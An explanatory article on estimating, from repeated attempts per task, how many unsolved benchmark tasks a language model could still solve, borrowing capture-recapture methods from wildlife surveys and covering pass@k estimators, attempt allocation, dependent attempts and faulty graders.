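# Estimating how many unsolved tasks a model could still solve from its repeated attempts

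## What repeated attempts can be asked to estimate

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, with a rule for marking answers right or wrong, used to measure what an AI model can do. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Many evaluation teams therefore run a model repeatedly on every task. Each independent run on one task is an *attempt*, and a *grader* (a test suite, an answer key, a proof checker or a judge) marks it solved or not solved. After ten or a hundred attempts per task, some tasks remain unsolved. The model would eventually solve some of these with more attempts, but would never solve the others. The counts so far give some information about how many tasks are in each group. Statisticians who count wild animals have worked on a closely related problem for decades.

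Every such count applies to a particular *set-up*, the fixed combination of model, prompt, tools, sampling settings, resource limits and grader used for the attempts. A longer time limit or a different prompt makes a new set-up, which may have different success rates.

### Why coverage rises

*Coverage*, which many papers write as pass@k, is the expected share of tasks that a set-up solves at least once in k attempts per task. A coverage curve plots this share against k, and it can rise a long way. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

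The curve rises even though the model learns nothing between attempts. Suppose the set-up has a fixed chance p of solving a given task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the tasks gives the *failure share*, R(k), which is the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts. Coverage, the expected share solved at least once, is 1 − R(k). Here is the arithmetic for a benchmark of four invented tasks.

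| Attempts per task | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 | Coverage | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

(Middle columns: chance of at least one success on the task, rounded.)

An evaluator who stops at ten attempts will probably see ten failures on the task with p = 0.01 and will certainly see ten on the task with p = 0. If both sets of attempts all fail, the evaluator can't use the results to tell the tasks apart.

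A score from single attempts mixes tasks that a model cannot solve with tasks that it solves unreliably, as Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) point out in *Blind Spots*, so a low score may reflect the model's limits or too few attempts. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, 32 times on each of the 100 command-line tasks in a benchmark called TBLite, with a fresh environment for every attempt. Single attempts succeeded 42.0% of the time, while coverage at 32 attempts reached 85.0%, so unreliability accounts for 43 of the 58 points that the model appeared to lack. On a harder benchmark, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, coverage rose from 21.6% to 56.2%, leaving 43.8% of the tasks unsolved. Some of the 15 unsolved TBLite tasks may still be solvable, because a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt stays unsolved through 32 attempts slightly more than half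 the time.

Coverage measures the share of tasks a set-up can solve in at least one attempt. It overstates what a user would receive whenever nobody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. When Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose the most promising of its 32 attempts at each TBLite task, the chosen attempt was correct for 54.2% of tasks.

### Tasks as animals, attempts as trapping nights

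Biologists who want to know how many hares live in a valley set traps, mark and release the animals they catch, and then trap again. The University of Idaho's *WLF 448* (2008), course notes on wildlife populations, explains the reasoning for two nights of trapping. Suppose the biologists catch, mark and release 50 animals on the first night, then catch 40 on the second, 10 of them marked. If marked and unmarked animals are equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole population. With N as the population size, 50/N = 10/40, so N is 200.

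The smaller the share of marked animals in the second catch, the larger the population probably is and the more of it the first night missed. Fewster (2015) calls learning about recapture pivotal to the method, because it reveals animals in a closed population that were present all along but never entered a trap.

Longer surveys have more nights, called *capture occasions*. Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, record the results in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each animal and a column for each occasion. Repeated attempts on a benchmark produce the same kind of table. Each row is a task, each column is one attempt at every task, and a one marks a solve instead of a capture.

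| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Times solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of tasks with at least one solve rises from 25% after the first round to 50% and then 75%, where it stays. The order of the rounds is arbitrary, and the usual estimate of coverage averages over it. The model could solve task B even though it failed four of its five attempts. If a benchmark has many tasks with results like B's, the model could probably also solve some of the tasks it has failed on every attempt.

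The simplest survey model rests on four assumptions, which Otis and colleagues set out. The population is closed, so that no animal arrives or leaves. Animals keep their marks. The surveyors record every mark correctly. Every animal has the same constant chance of capture on each occasion. A benchmark satisfies the closure and marking assumptions almost for free, because its task list does not change and no task loses its identity. Correct recording falls to the grader, which can err. Equal chances are out of the question for most benchmarks, as they are for most animals, and the monograph is largely about what to do instead. Its basic models differ in how they let the chance of capture vary:

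- M0, equal catchability: every animal has the same chance on every occasion.
- Mh, catchability that varies by animal (h for heterogeneity): each animal has its own chance, and keeps it throughout.
- Mt, catchability that varies by occasion: all animals share one chance on a given night, but a cold, rainy night may lower it.
- Mb, catchability that changes after first capture: animals become "trap happy" or "trap shy".

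Adding the combinations of these effects makes eight models in all, as Pollock (2002) notes.

Independent attempts on tasks of unequal difficulty fit Mh. Brown and colleagues generated every attempt at a problem with the same prompt and settings and kept the attempts isolated from one another, so no round had an advantage and an early success could not make a later one more likely. The epidemiological study *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* sets aside the behaviour model for a similar reason, since one record of a patient should not change the chance of another. Tasks also differ widely in difficulty. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 of 128 grade-school mathematics problems in at least three quarters of its attempts, and five of the 128 in a tenth or fewer.

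The fit depends on how the team runs the attempts. If a provider updates the model partway through, the rounds are no longer alike and Mt becomes relevant again. If an agent can read notes from an earlier attempt, the situation resembles Mb.

A statistical model that assumes all animals are equally easy to catch can badly underestimate the population when they are not. Otis and colleagues simulated a population of 400 in which 200 animals had a 5% chance of capture per occasion, 100 had a 15% chance and 100 had a 50% chance. Five occasions catch about 198 different animals from such a population, on average. The estimator for Mb gave an average of 258, and the estimator for Mt was 43% too low. The Mt estimate is too low because the easily caught animals are recaptured often, which makes the survey look almost complete. The Mb estimate uses only first captures, which fall quickly once most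 of the easily caught animals are marked, as if few animals were left to catch. Neither estimate accounts for most of the 200 animals that are hardest to catch. An evaluator who made the same mistake would report that an AI model could solve few more tasks when it could solve many.

Unfortunately, Mh is also the difficult model in the family. Pollock says that it has given statisticians theoretical trouble, and Otis and colleagues concede that they have no completely satisfactory estimator for it. They treat each animal's chance of capture as a draw from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. For a benchmark, this is the *difficulty distribution*, the distribution of per-task success probabilities. The last column contains all the table's information about this distribution, namely how many tasks the set-up solved once, twice, three times and so on. It does not matter which rounds produced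 the successes.

### Where the analogy breaks

In a wildlife survey, row D would be missing from the table, because nobody can record an animal that nobody has seen. The biologist wants to estimate how many such rows are missing. The evaluator has row D, can read the task's text and all five failed attempts, and knows the size of the benchmark before the first attempt starts. But the evaluator does not know whether D belongs in the population at all. The University of Idaho notes define N as the *catchable* population, and the corresponding quantity on a benchmark is the number of tasks with a success probability above zero. The tasks in this population that have not yet been solved are the *hidden solvable tasks*. Their number cannot exceed the number of unsolved tasks, whereas a hare survey has no such upper limit.

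Ecologists have another method that fits this situation better, because it starts from a known list of places. In *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) estimated what share of 32 wetland sites in Maryland had American toads. Volunteers can visit a site and miss the toads that live there, so a site without sightings may still be occupied. The model estimated that toads occupied 49% of the sites, which was 44% higher than the share where observers had found them. For spring peepers, a small frog, the correction was from 83% to 85%. Here, a site corresponds to a task, the presence of toads to a success probability above zero, and a sighting to a solve.

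The method does not transfer directly, for two reasons. First, in simulations its estimates were generally unbiased when the chance of detecting a resident species was above 0.3, but the tasks that matter most in an evaluation have a far lower chance of being solved on any one attempt. Brown and colleagues found problems that a model solved in 1% of attempts or fewer. Second, and more basically, whether a model "can" solve a task is a much less definite fact than whether a toad lives at a pond, which does not depend on who looks.

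### Three targets

At least three quantities can pass for "the tasks this model cannot solve".

The most concrete of these quantities is the failure share at a stated larger budget, which is the share of all benchmark tasks that would remain unsolved after, say, 1,000 attempts each under the same set-up. Anyone with enough money can check a forecast of this share directly by running the attempts. Statisticians state the classical problem of unseen species in much the same form. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) define the target as the number of new species that would turn up in m additional samples, so the question is incomplete without a value for m.

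The *zero share* is the share of tasks whose success probability under the set-up is exactly zero. The failure share falls towards it with more attempts, approaching 25% in the four-task example above. No finite number of failures can establish the zero share, and the failure share at a modest budget can be far too high an estimate of it. In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the grader checked only the final answers. Coverage was 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% at 10,000. About 22 problems were unsolved after 100 attempts and two after 10,000, so about 20 of the 22 had a success probability above zero.

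No estimator can use one set-up's attempts to determine which tasks another set-up would solve. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 task token-auth-websocket, Suvarna and colleagues recorded no successes in 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and 26 in 32 by GLM-5.2, a frontier model with open weights. The small model's failures are almost no evidence about whether the task is feasible. To learn what a stronger model or a better set of tools would do, someone has to run that set-up.

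### Why the question needs a budget

Almost no tasks belong to the zero share, though it sounds closest of these quantities to the ordinary meaning of "cannot". Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will achieve perfect coverage with unlimited samples. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and plain sampling leaves every token in the vocabulary some chance at every step. A correct answer is a finite string of tokens, so its probability is a product of positive numbers and is itself positive. If an answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each right token a probability of one half, for example, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 in 10^61, which is above zero but too small for anyone ever to see the model produce it.

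If a model counts as able to solve any task on which its success probability is above zero, then almost every model can solve almost every task, and the share of tasks with zero probability doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. The probability can be exactly zero when the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, the output limit is too short for any correct answer, or the answer key is wrong. But these zeros result from the settings or the grader, so they are weak evidence about the model's ability.

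Brown and colleagues tested eight models from Pythia, a family of small open models, on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. None of the eight solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. The argument from unlimited samples would still count those problems as solvable, which shows how far the literal reading can be from a useful one. The failures don't refute that argument, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 10,000 times in a row 99% of the time.

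Specifying a budget of attempts removes the difficulty, as Suvarna and colleagues do when they speak of tasks outside a model's reach "at budget n". The budget has to come from the purpose of the evaluation, because results may keep improving with more attempts. According to Brown and colleagues, AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million samples per problem. A company that wants to know what its customers will get from a coding assistant may care about five attempts, while a team that wants to know whether a well-funded attacker could extract a dangerous result has reason to ask about many thousands. The budget can also be set by cost. Brown and colleagues paid 0.72 US cents per attempt for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. At that price, 250 attempts on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite cost $540, ten thousand on each cost $21,600, and a million on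 each cost $2.16 million.

If a team has made n attempts on each of N tasks and is interested in a budget of K attempts per task, the number of hidden tasks is the number of further tasks the set-up is expected to solve between attempt n and attempt K, which is N × (R(n) − R(K)). In the four-task example, going from 10 attempts to 100 should add about 0.9 of a task, and going from 100 to 1,000 should add about 0.4.

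## Running the attempts and computing the observed curve

A team can measure the failure share R(n) directly, as long as each attempt is an independent trial of the same set-up, but it has to forecast R(K), the failure share at the larger budget.

### Fixing the set-up and keeping the records

One early choice is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which can raise coverage over many attempts because only one answer has to be right. A team interested in coverage at a thousand attempts should choose the best temperature for a thousand and use it for the whole curve,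 because picking the best temperature for each point would mix results from different set-ups. Brown and colleagues tried four temperatures on 50 of the SWE-bench Lite issues before choosing 1.6 for the full run.

Brown and colleagues also limited the length of each answer to 200 tokens for a formal proof, 512 for a mathematics problem and 1,024 for a competition program. The model therefore could not have produced a 300-token proof, however many attempts it made.

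Some attempts end because the infrastructure around the model breaks. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, counts sandbox crashes and API timeouts as failures, which keeps its scores comparable with official leaderboards. But if the sandbox crashes on every attempt at a task, that task will look impossible. Dropping the crashed attempts can also mislead, because hard tasks probably need longer attempts, which have more time to crash. It is safer to record crashes under a separate code and compute the curve twice, once counting them as failures and once leaving them out.

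For every attempt, the team should store the task, the round, the result, the reason the attempt ended and the full transcript. The team needs the individual results because a table of final percentages doesn't show how many times each task was solved. The transcripts let the team regrade the attempts if the grader turns out to be faulty.

### From solve counts to a coverage curve

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and used all 200 to estimate coverage for every number of attempts up to 100. They warn that coverage at five attempts, for example, can vary a lot from one run to the next if it is measured by making only five attempts per task and counting the tasks solved at least once.

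Their method works task by task. Suppose the set-up solved a task c times in n attempts, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only failures. The share of picks with at least one solve is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the estimated chance that the model solves the task at least once in k attempts. The average over all tasks is the estimated coverage.

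The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would equal the true value. Any k attempts picked before seeing the results are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt failed, so it also equals (1 − p)^k on average.

The formula can involve enormous numbers, such as C(10,000, 5,000), which has about 3,000 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid computing them by simplifying the ratio to a product of c small factors, (1 − k/i) for each i from n − c + 1 to n.

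In this invented data set, a set-up attempts each of 100 tasks ten times, and Qc is the number of tasks it solves exactly c times.

| Times solved (c) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks (Qc) | 30 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Share of 2-attempt picks with no solve | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
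| Share of 5-attempt picks with no solve | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each number of tasks by its share in the bottom row gives the number expected to remain unsolved after five attempts. The 30 unsolved tasks contribute 30, the 12 tasks with one solve contribute 6, the 8 with two solves contribute about 1.8, and the rest contribute about 0.6 in total. The sum is about 38.4 tasks, so coverage at five attempts is 0.616. The same steps give the other points on the curve.

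| Attempts per task | Coverage | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

The curve is still rising at its right-hand end. Coverage at nine attempts is 0.688, so the tenth round added 1.2 tasks on average.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed solve rate c/n in place of p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of coverage. On the invented data, the estimate is 0.648 at ten attempts, even though the set-up solved 70 of the 100 tasks in ten attempts. A task solved once in ten attempts, for example, is given a 10% chance of success per attempt, which implies a 35% chance that all ten attempts fail. In general, (1 − p)^k curves upwards as a function of p, so random errors in p raise its average and make the coverage estimate too low.

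The unbiased estimator works only up to k = n, because it relies on choosing k attempts from the n that were run. No other estimator based on c can be unbiased for every p when k is larger than n. The expected value of any such estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true chance of a solve in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. To estimate coverage at 100 attempts from only ten, an analyst has to assume something about the difficulty distribution or accept a range of answers.

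### Ten thousand attempts per task

Brown and colleagues' founding study of coverage at large budgets used five benchmarks: 128 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K; 128 problems from MATH; 130 theorems from MiniF2F-MATH, which a model must prove in the formal language Lean; 140 problems from CodeContests; and the issues in SWE-bench Lite. They ran 10,000 attempts per task on the first four. Cost limited them to 250 per task on SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a long exchange between the model and a set of programming tools.

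| Benchmark | Model | Coverage at a smaller budget | Coverage at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1 attempt) | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |

Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, produced roughly 300 correct programs in 1.4 million attempts on CodeContests, which solved about ten of the 140 problems. With one attempt per problem, it would most likely have scored zero. Faulty graders distort some of the figures on the two programming benchmarks, but the curves also rise on the mathematics benchmarks.

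Repeated attempts with a weak model can also solve more issues, at lower cost, than single attempts with a strong one. With the same programming tools, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. One attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model would have a different difficulty distribution on the same tasks. But the data are public, and researchers still use them to test estimators. An analyst can hide most of the 10,000 attempts, forecast from the rest and check the result against the full record. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tests its forecasts this way.

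Several 2026 studies have shorter curves. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measures coverage up to 128 attempts per task, and *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 64. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) report coverage at up to 20 attempts for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, on about 500 simulated business tasks. They compare the model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Training clearly raised the single-attempt score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost vanished at 20. An evaluator who saw only the single-attempt scores could have concluded that the trained model could solve many more of the tasks.

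### More tasks or more attempts

An observed curve has sampling error, which is larger for some values of k than for others. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for one task. With q = 1 − p for the chance of failure, it is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

w(r) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)),

where w(r) is the probability that two random picks of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. The overlap matters because two picks that share attempts also share their results. At k = 1 the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, and at k = n to q^n − q^(2n). For a task with p = 0.1 and ten attempts, the standard error is 0.09 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 10. At k = n only one pick exists, so the estimate for a task is either 0 or 1.

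Averaging over 100 tasks shrinks these errors. If we use the observed solve rates as the true probabilities, the standard error of coverage in the invented data is about 0.010 at one attempt and 0.019 at ten. The second figure is probably too small. The 30 unsolved tasks, which are of most interest here, have observed solve rates of zero, so the formula assigns them no error. Milletarì and Kundu warn against taking this as proof that their true probabilities are zero.

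A Bayesian calculation avoids the false certainty. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) recommends estimating a model's success probability, p, together with a credible interval, partly because rankings by pass@k are unstable when attempts are few. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, the average estimate of p after ten failures in ten attempts is 1/12. Applied separately to all 30 unsolved tasks, that starting assumption treats every task as solvable before the analyst has seen any results, so it cannot show how many of them are.

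Whether to buy more tasks or more attempts depends on what the team wants to generalise to. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks as a random sample from a wider population and split the variance of the average single-attempt score into two parts. With M tasks and n attempts at each, it is

(variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n).

More attempts per task reduce only the second part. In the invented data, the between-task variance is about 0.125 and the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.111, which gives a standard error of 0.037. Doubling the attempts per task would lower it to 0.036, while doubling the tasks, which requires the same total number of attempts, would lower it to 0.026. An analyst who treated all 1,000 attempts as separate tasks would underestimate the standard error. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, that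 mistake made it almost three times too small.

For the unsolved tasks on a fixed benchmark, the benchmark's tasks are the whole population of interest, so sampling tasks adds no variance and only more attempts at those tasks can make the estimate more precise. Using the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 tasks, one per task, would give a more precise average score for the wider population of tasks, but it would not show what a second attempt would add.

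*Guided-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, varies the number of attempts by benchmark. It uses 128 attempts per problem on small sets of very hard competition mathematics, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and 16 on two sets of 500 moderately difficult problems. The paper argues that the hard sets need more attempts to show how much a method can solve.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* supports its choice of 64 attempts by recomputing coverage from random subsets of 32 and 48 attempts. The averages typically changed by less than 0.006, and by less than 0.02 at worst. This supports the coverage estimates at small k, but it is weak evidence that 64 attempts are enough to find the solvable tasks, because the subsets come from the same 64 attempts and cannot contain a successful attempt that the full set lacks.

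### Giving hard tasks more attempts

Equal allocation uses most of the invented budget on tasks whose status is soon clear. The set-up made 700 of its 1,000 attempts on tasks that it solved at least once. Kazdan and colleagues propose an adaptive rule that makes the next attempt on the task with the fewest successes. If several tasks tie, the next attempt goes to the one with the fewest attempts so far, chosen at random if there is still a tie. Once the set-up has solved a task, it doesn't attempt that task again until it has solved every other task at least once.

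The invented data show how many attempts this can save. If a task's c solves fall at random among its ten attempts, the first solve takes 11/(c + 1) attempts on average, so solving each of the 70 solved tasks once would take about 173 attempts. The remaining 827 of the 1,000 attempts would give the 30 unsolved tasks about 28 each, instead of the ten they get under equal allocation.

Kazdan and colleagues back the idea with a calculation of the best possible allocation for a simple estimator, the one that puts the observed solve rate in place of p. If someone knew the true probabilities, the ideal number of attempts on a task would be proportional to

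√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

For coverage at k attempts, a task should get the most attempts when its success probability p is 1/(2k). At k = 100, a task with p = 0.005 should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.05. A task with p = 0 should get none, since its results never vary. The evaluator doesn't know which tasks have p = 0, and the adaptive rule keeps attempting them until the budget runs out. The proof that the fitted model converges as the budget grows assumes that no task has p = 0.

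In simulations by Kazdan and colleagues, the adaptive rule did much better than equal allocation when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones. It made little difference when most tasks were hard, because few early solves freed attempts for other tasks. On real benchmarks, they found it difficult to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of their fitting method.

The rule also changes which calculations are valid. If a task has p = 0.1 and the team stops at the first solve, solves per attempt average about 0.26, because a solve on the first attempt counts as 100%. The unbiased estimator assumes that the team fixed n in advance, and the counts Q0 to Q10 are meaningful only when every task has the same number of attempts. A model fitted by maximum likelihood, such as Kazdan and colleagues', can still use the data, because the choice of the next task depends only on results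 already observed.

A team can get much of the benefit and keep the calculations simple by running ten equal rounds, computing the curve, and then continuing with only the unsolved tasks. It doesn't need to rerun solved tasks to find the share that the set-up solves within 40 attempts. In the invented example, this takes at most 900 further attempts, compared with 3,000 for 30 more rounds on every task.

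### When attempts influence one another

These calculations assume that all attempts at a given task are independent and equally likely to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model reflects on its earlier failures, uses test results to repair its code or adapts an attack on another model's safeguards. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a cruder error, in which evaluators take n to be the number of test cases for a single program instead of the number of attempts. A program that passes seven of its ten tests counts as one failed attempt.

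Shared memory causes the same kind of problem but is harder to notice. Suppose an agent saves notes in a folder that later attempts can read. It fails a task five times, learns from the notes and then solves the task five times. With c = 5 and n = 10, the estimator gives a 50% chance of a solve in one attempt and a 99.6% chance in five. But an agent that starts each attempt with an empty folder might fail nearly every time, as this one did in its first five attempts.

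An agent may use feedback freely within an attempt, as long as nothing carries over to the next attempt. Brown and colleagues count a whole multi-turn exchange on a SWE-bench issue as one attempt. A team that wants to study learning from failure can likewise define an attempt as a chain of five tries and run many separate chains.

The stored results can reveal some kinds of dependence between attempts. If attempts are independent and p is constant, every order of a task's solves and failures is equally likely. Five failures followed by five solves is one of 252 possible orders, so one such row among 100 tasks is unremarkable, but several would suggest memory. In the invented data, each round should have about 37.6 solves in total, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. A steady climb from 30 to 45 would suggest that the agent is learning or that the provider has changed the model, while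 a single very low round looks more like an outage. To test a suspected trend, the analyst can shuffle the order of results within each task many times and see how often a trend as strong appears by chance. Both checks need the order of the results, which each task's solve count doesn't record.

Copied attempts are harder to spot. If a cache returns the first answer to every later request, the invented set-up would show about 38 tasks with ten solves, 62 with none and a flat curve at 0.38. A benchmark made up only of trivial and impossible tasks would produce the same table, and shuffling would not distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to compare the transcripts. If they are identical, ten failures on an unsolved task provide no more evidence than one.

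## Checking the grader before counting unsolved tasks

Even when every attempt is independent, grader errors can make the solve counts wrong. A grader can pass an incorrect attempt (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). These errors matter most on tasks with few or no recorded solves, because a single false positive can make an impossible task look solvable, and a faulty answer key can make a task the model solves easily look unsolved.

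### How grading errors enter the curve

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task is correct. Let a be the share of incorrect attempts that the grader passes, and b the share of correct attempts that it fails. The chance that an attempt earns a recorded pass is then

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a.

The observed coverage curve follows this recorded chance instead of p. Here are four invented tasks.

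| Task | Recorded chance of a pass | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, grader passes 1 wrong attempt in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| p = 0.02, perfect grader | 0.02 | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| p = 0.02, grader fails half of correct attempts | 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| p = 0.9, wrong answer key, no false passes | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Last three columns: chance of at least one recorded solve, rounded.)

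Even if a grader wrongly passes only one attempt in 1,000, 63% of the impossible tasks will look solved after 1,000 attempts per task, and nearly all of them will after 10,000. The curve keeps climbing towards 100% whether or not the model can do the tasks. A wrong answer key has the opposite effect. The grader rejects every correct attempt (b = 1), so a task that the model gets right nine times in ten looks permanently unsolved, and the curve levels off too low. If the grader rejects only some of the correct attempts, the curve rises more slowly but ends at the same height.

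Both rates vary from task to task, so an average error rate for the whole benchmark is a poor guide to the rates on the unsolved tasks. The false-positive rate, a, also depends on the model. Most graders always give the same mark to the same answer, so a is usually the chance that a wrong attempt contains a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

In the invented data set of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, even a few grading errors can affect the estimate. Suppose the set-up cannot solve 33 of the tasks and the grader passes 1% of wrong attempts. After ten attempts, on average, about 30 of the 33 will have no recorded solves and three will have exactly one. The data contain 12 tasks with one solve, so a quarter of them could be false passes. Those three would raise the estimated number of further solvable tasks if the estimator depends on how many tasks were solved once.

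In principle, an analyst who knew a and b could calculate p from the recorded pass rate. This is little help on hard tasks, where p and a are both close to zero. To show with 95% confidence that a is below one in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 incorrect attempts with no false passes. Checking the few passes on hard tasks takes much less work.

### Wrong keys, strict tests and flaky tests

Brown and colleagues found grading faults in three of their five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked correct at least once on every problem except one, where all 10,000 attempts were marked wrong. That problem asks for a man's average loss on three horse races. He loses $5, wins $11 and then loses one and a half times his winnings, which is $16.50. The answer key mistakenly uses $15 for the third race, so it gives an average loss of $3 instead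 of $3.50.

The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the key on this problem, but only by giving wrong answers. The larger model's 10,000 attempts were all marked wrong, though many were probably right. The wrong key made the weaker model look more capable than the stronger one on it, and would have kept the larger model's coverage at 127 of 128 problems however many attempts it made.

The tests in CodeContests reject some correct programs, but not always all of them. When Brown and colleagues ran the benchmark's listed solutions, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions rejected at least one. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number, because a program generated them by altering existing tests. A correct program for such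 a problem passes only if it also happens to produce the output that the tests expect. If one correct program in five does so, the recorded chance of success is a fifth of the true one, and the model needs about five times as many attempts to reach the same coverage. If none does, the problem stays unsolved however many attempts the model makes.

Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite have flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same solution on different runs. For 30 of the 34, even the reference solution sometimes failed. Flaky tests can make the curve rise more slowly by rejecting correct solutions, but over 250 attempts they also give incorrect solutions many chances to pass by luck. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that doesn't sort its output passes only when the items happen to come out in the expected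 order.

Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on each solution to these issues and took the majority result. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a bad solution that passes 30% of single runs still passes a majority of 11 runs about 8% of the time, often enough to appear among 250 attempts. The researchers also recomputed the curve without the 34 issues and found the same trend. This is good evidence that flakiness did not create the overall rise in coverage, but it doesn't show which of the flaky issues were actually solved.

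### Weak tests make rare solves suspect

Tests can also be too lenient. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the case where a program keeps sampling answers until one passes the available tests. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that each have a basic test suite and a much more thorough extended one. They collected at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task from most models and 50 per MBPP task, kept the attempts that passed the basic tests, and ran the extended tests on those.

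Some attempts that passed were wrong. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The basic tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

Weaker models had a larger share of programs that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. This limits what repeated attempts can achieve without a better test. If 70% of a weak model's programs that pass the basic tests are correct, sampling until one passes gives at most 70% accuracy, so a strong model that is right 80% of the time in a single attempt will always do better. Several of the weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

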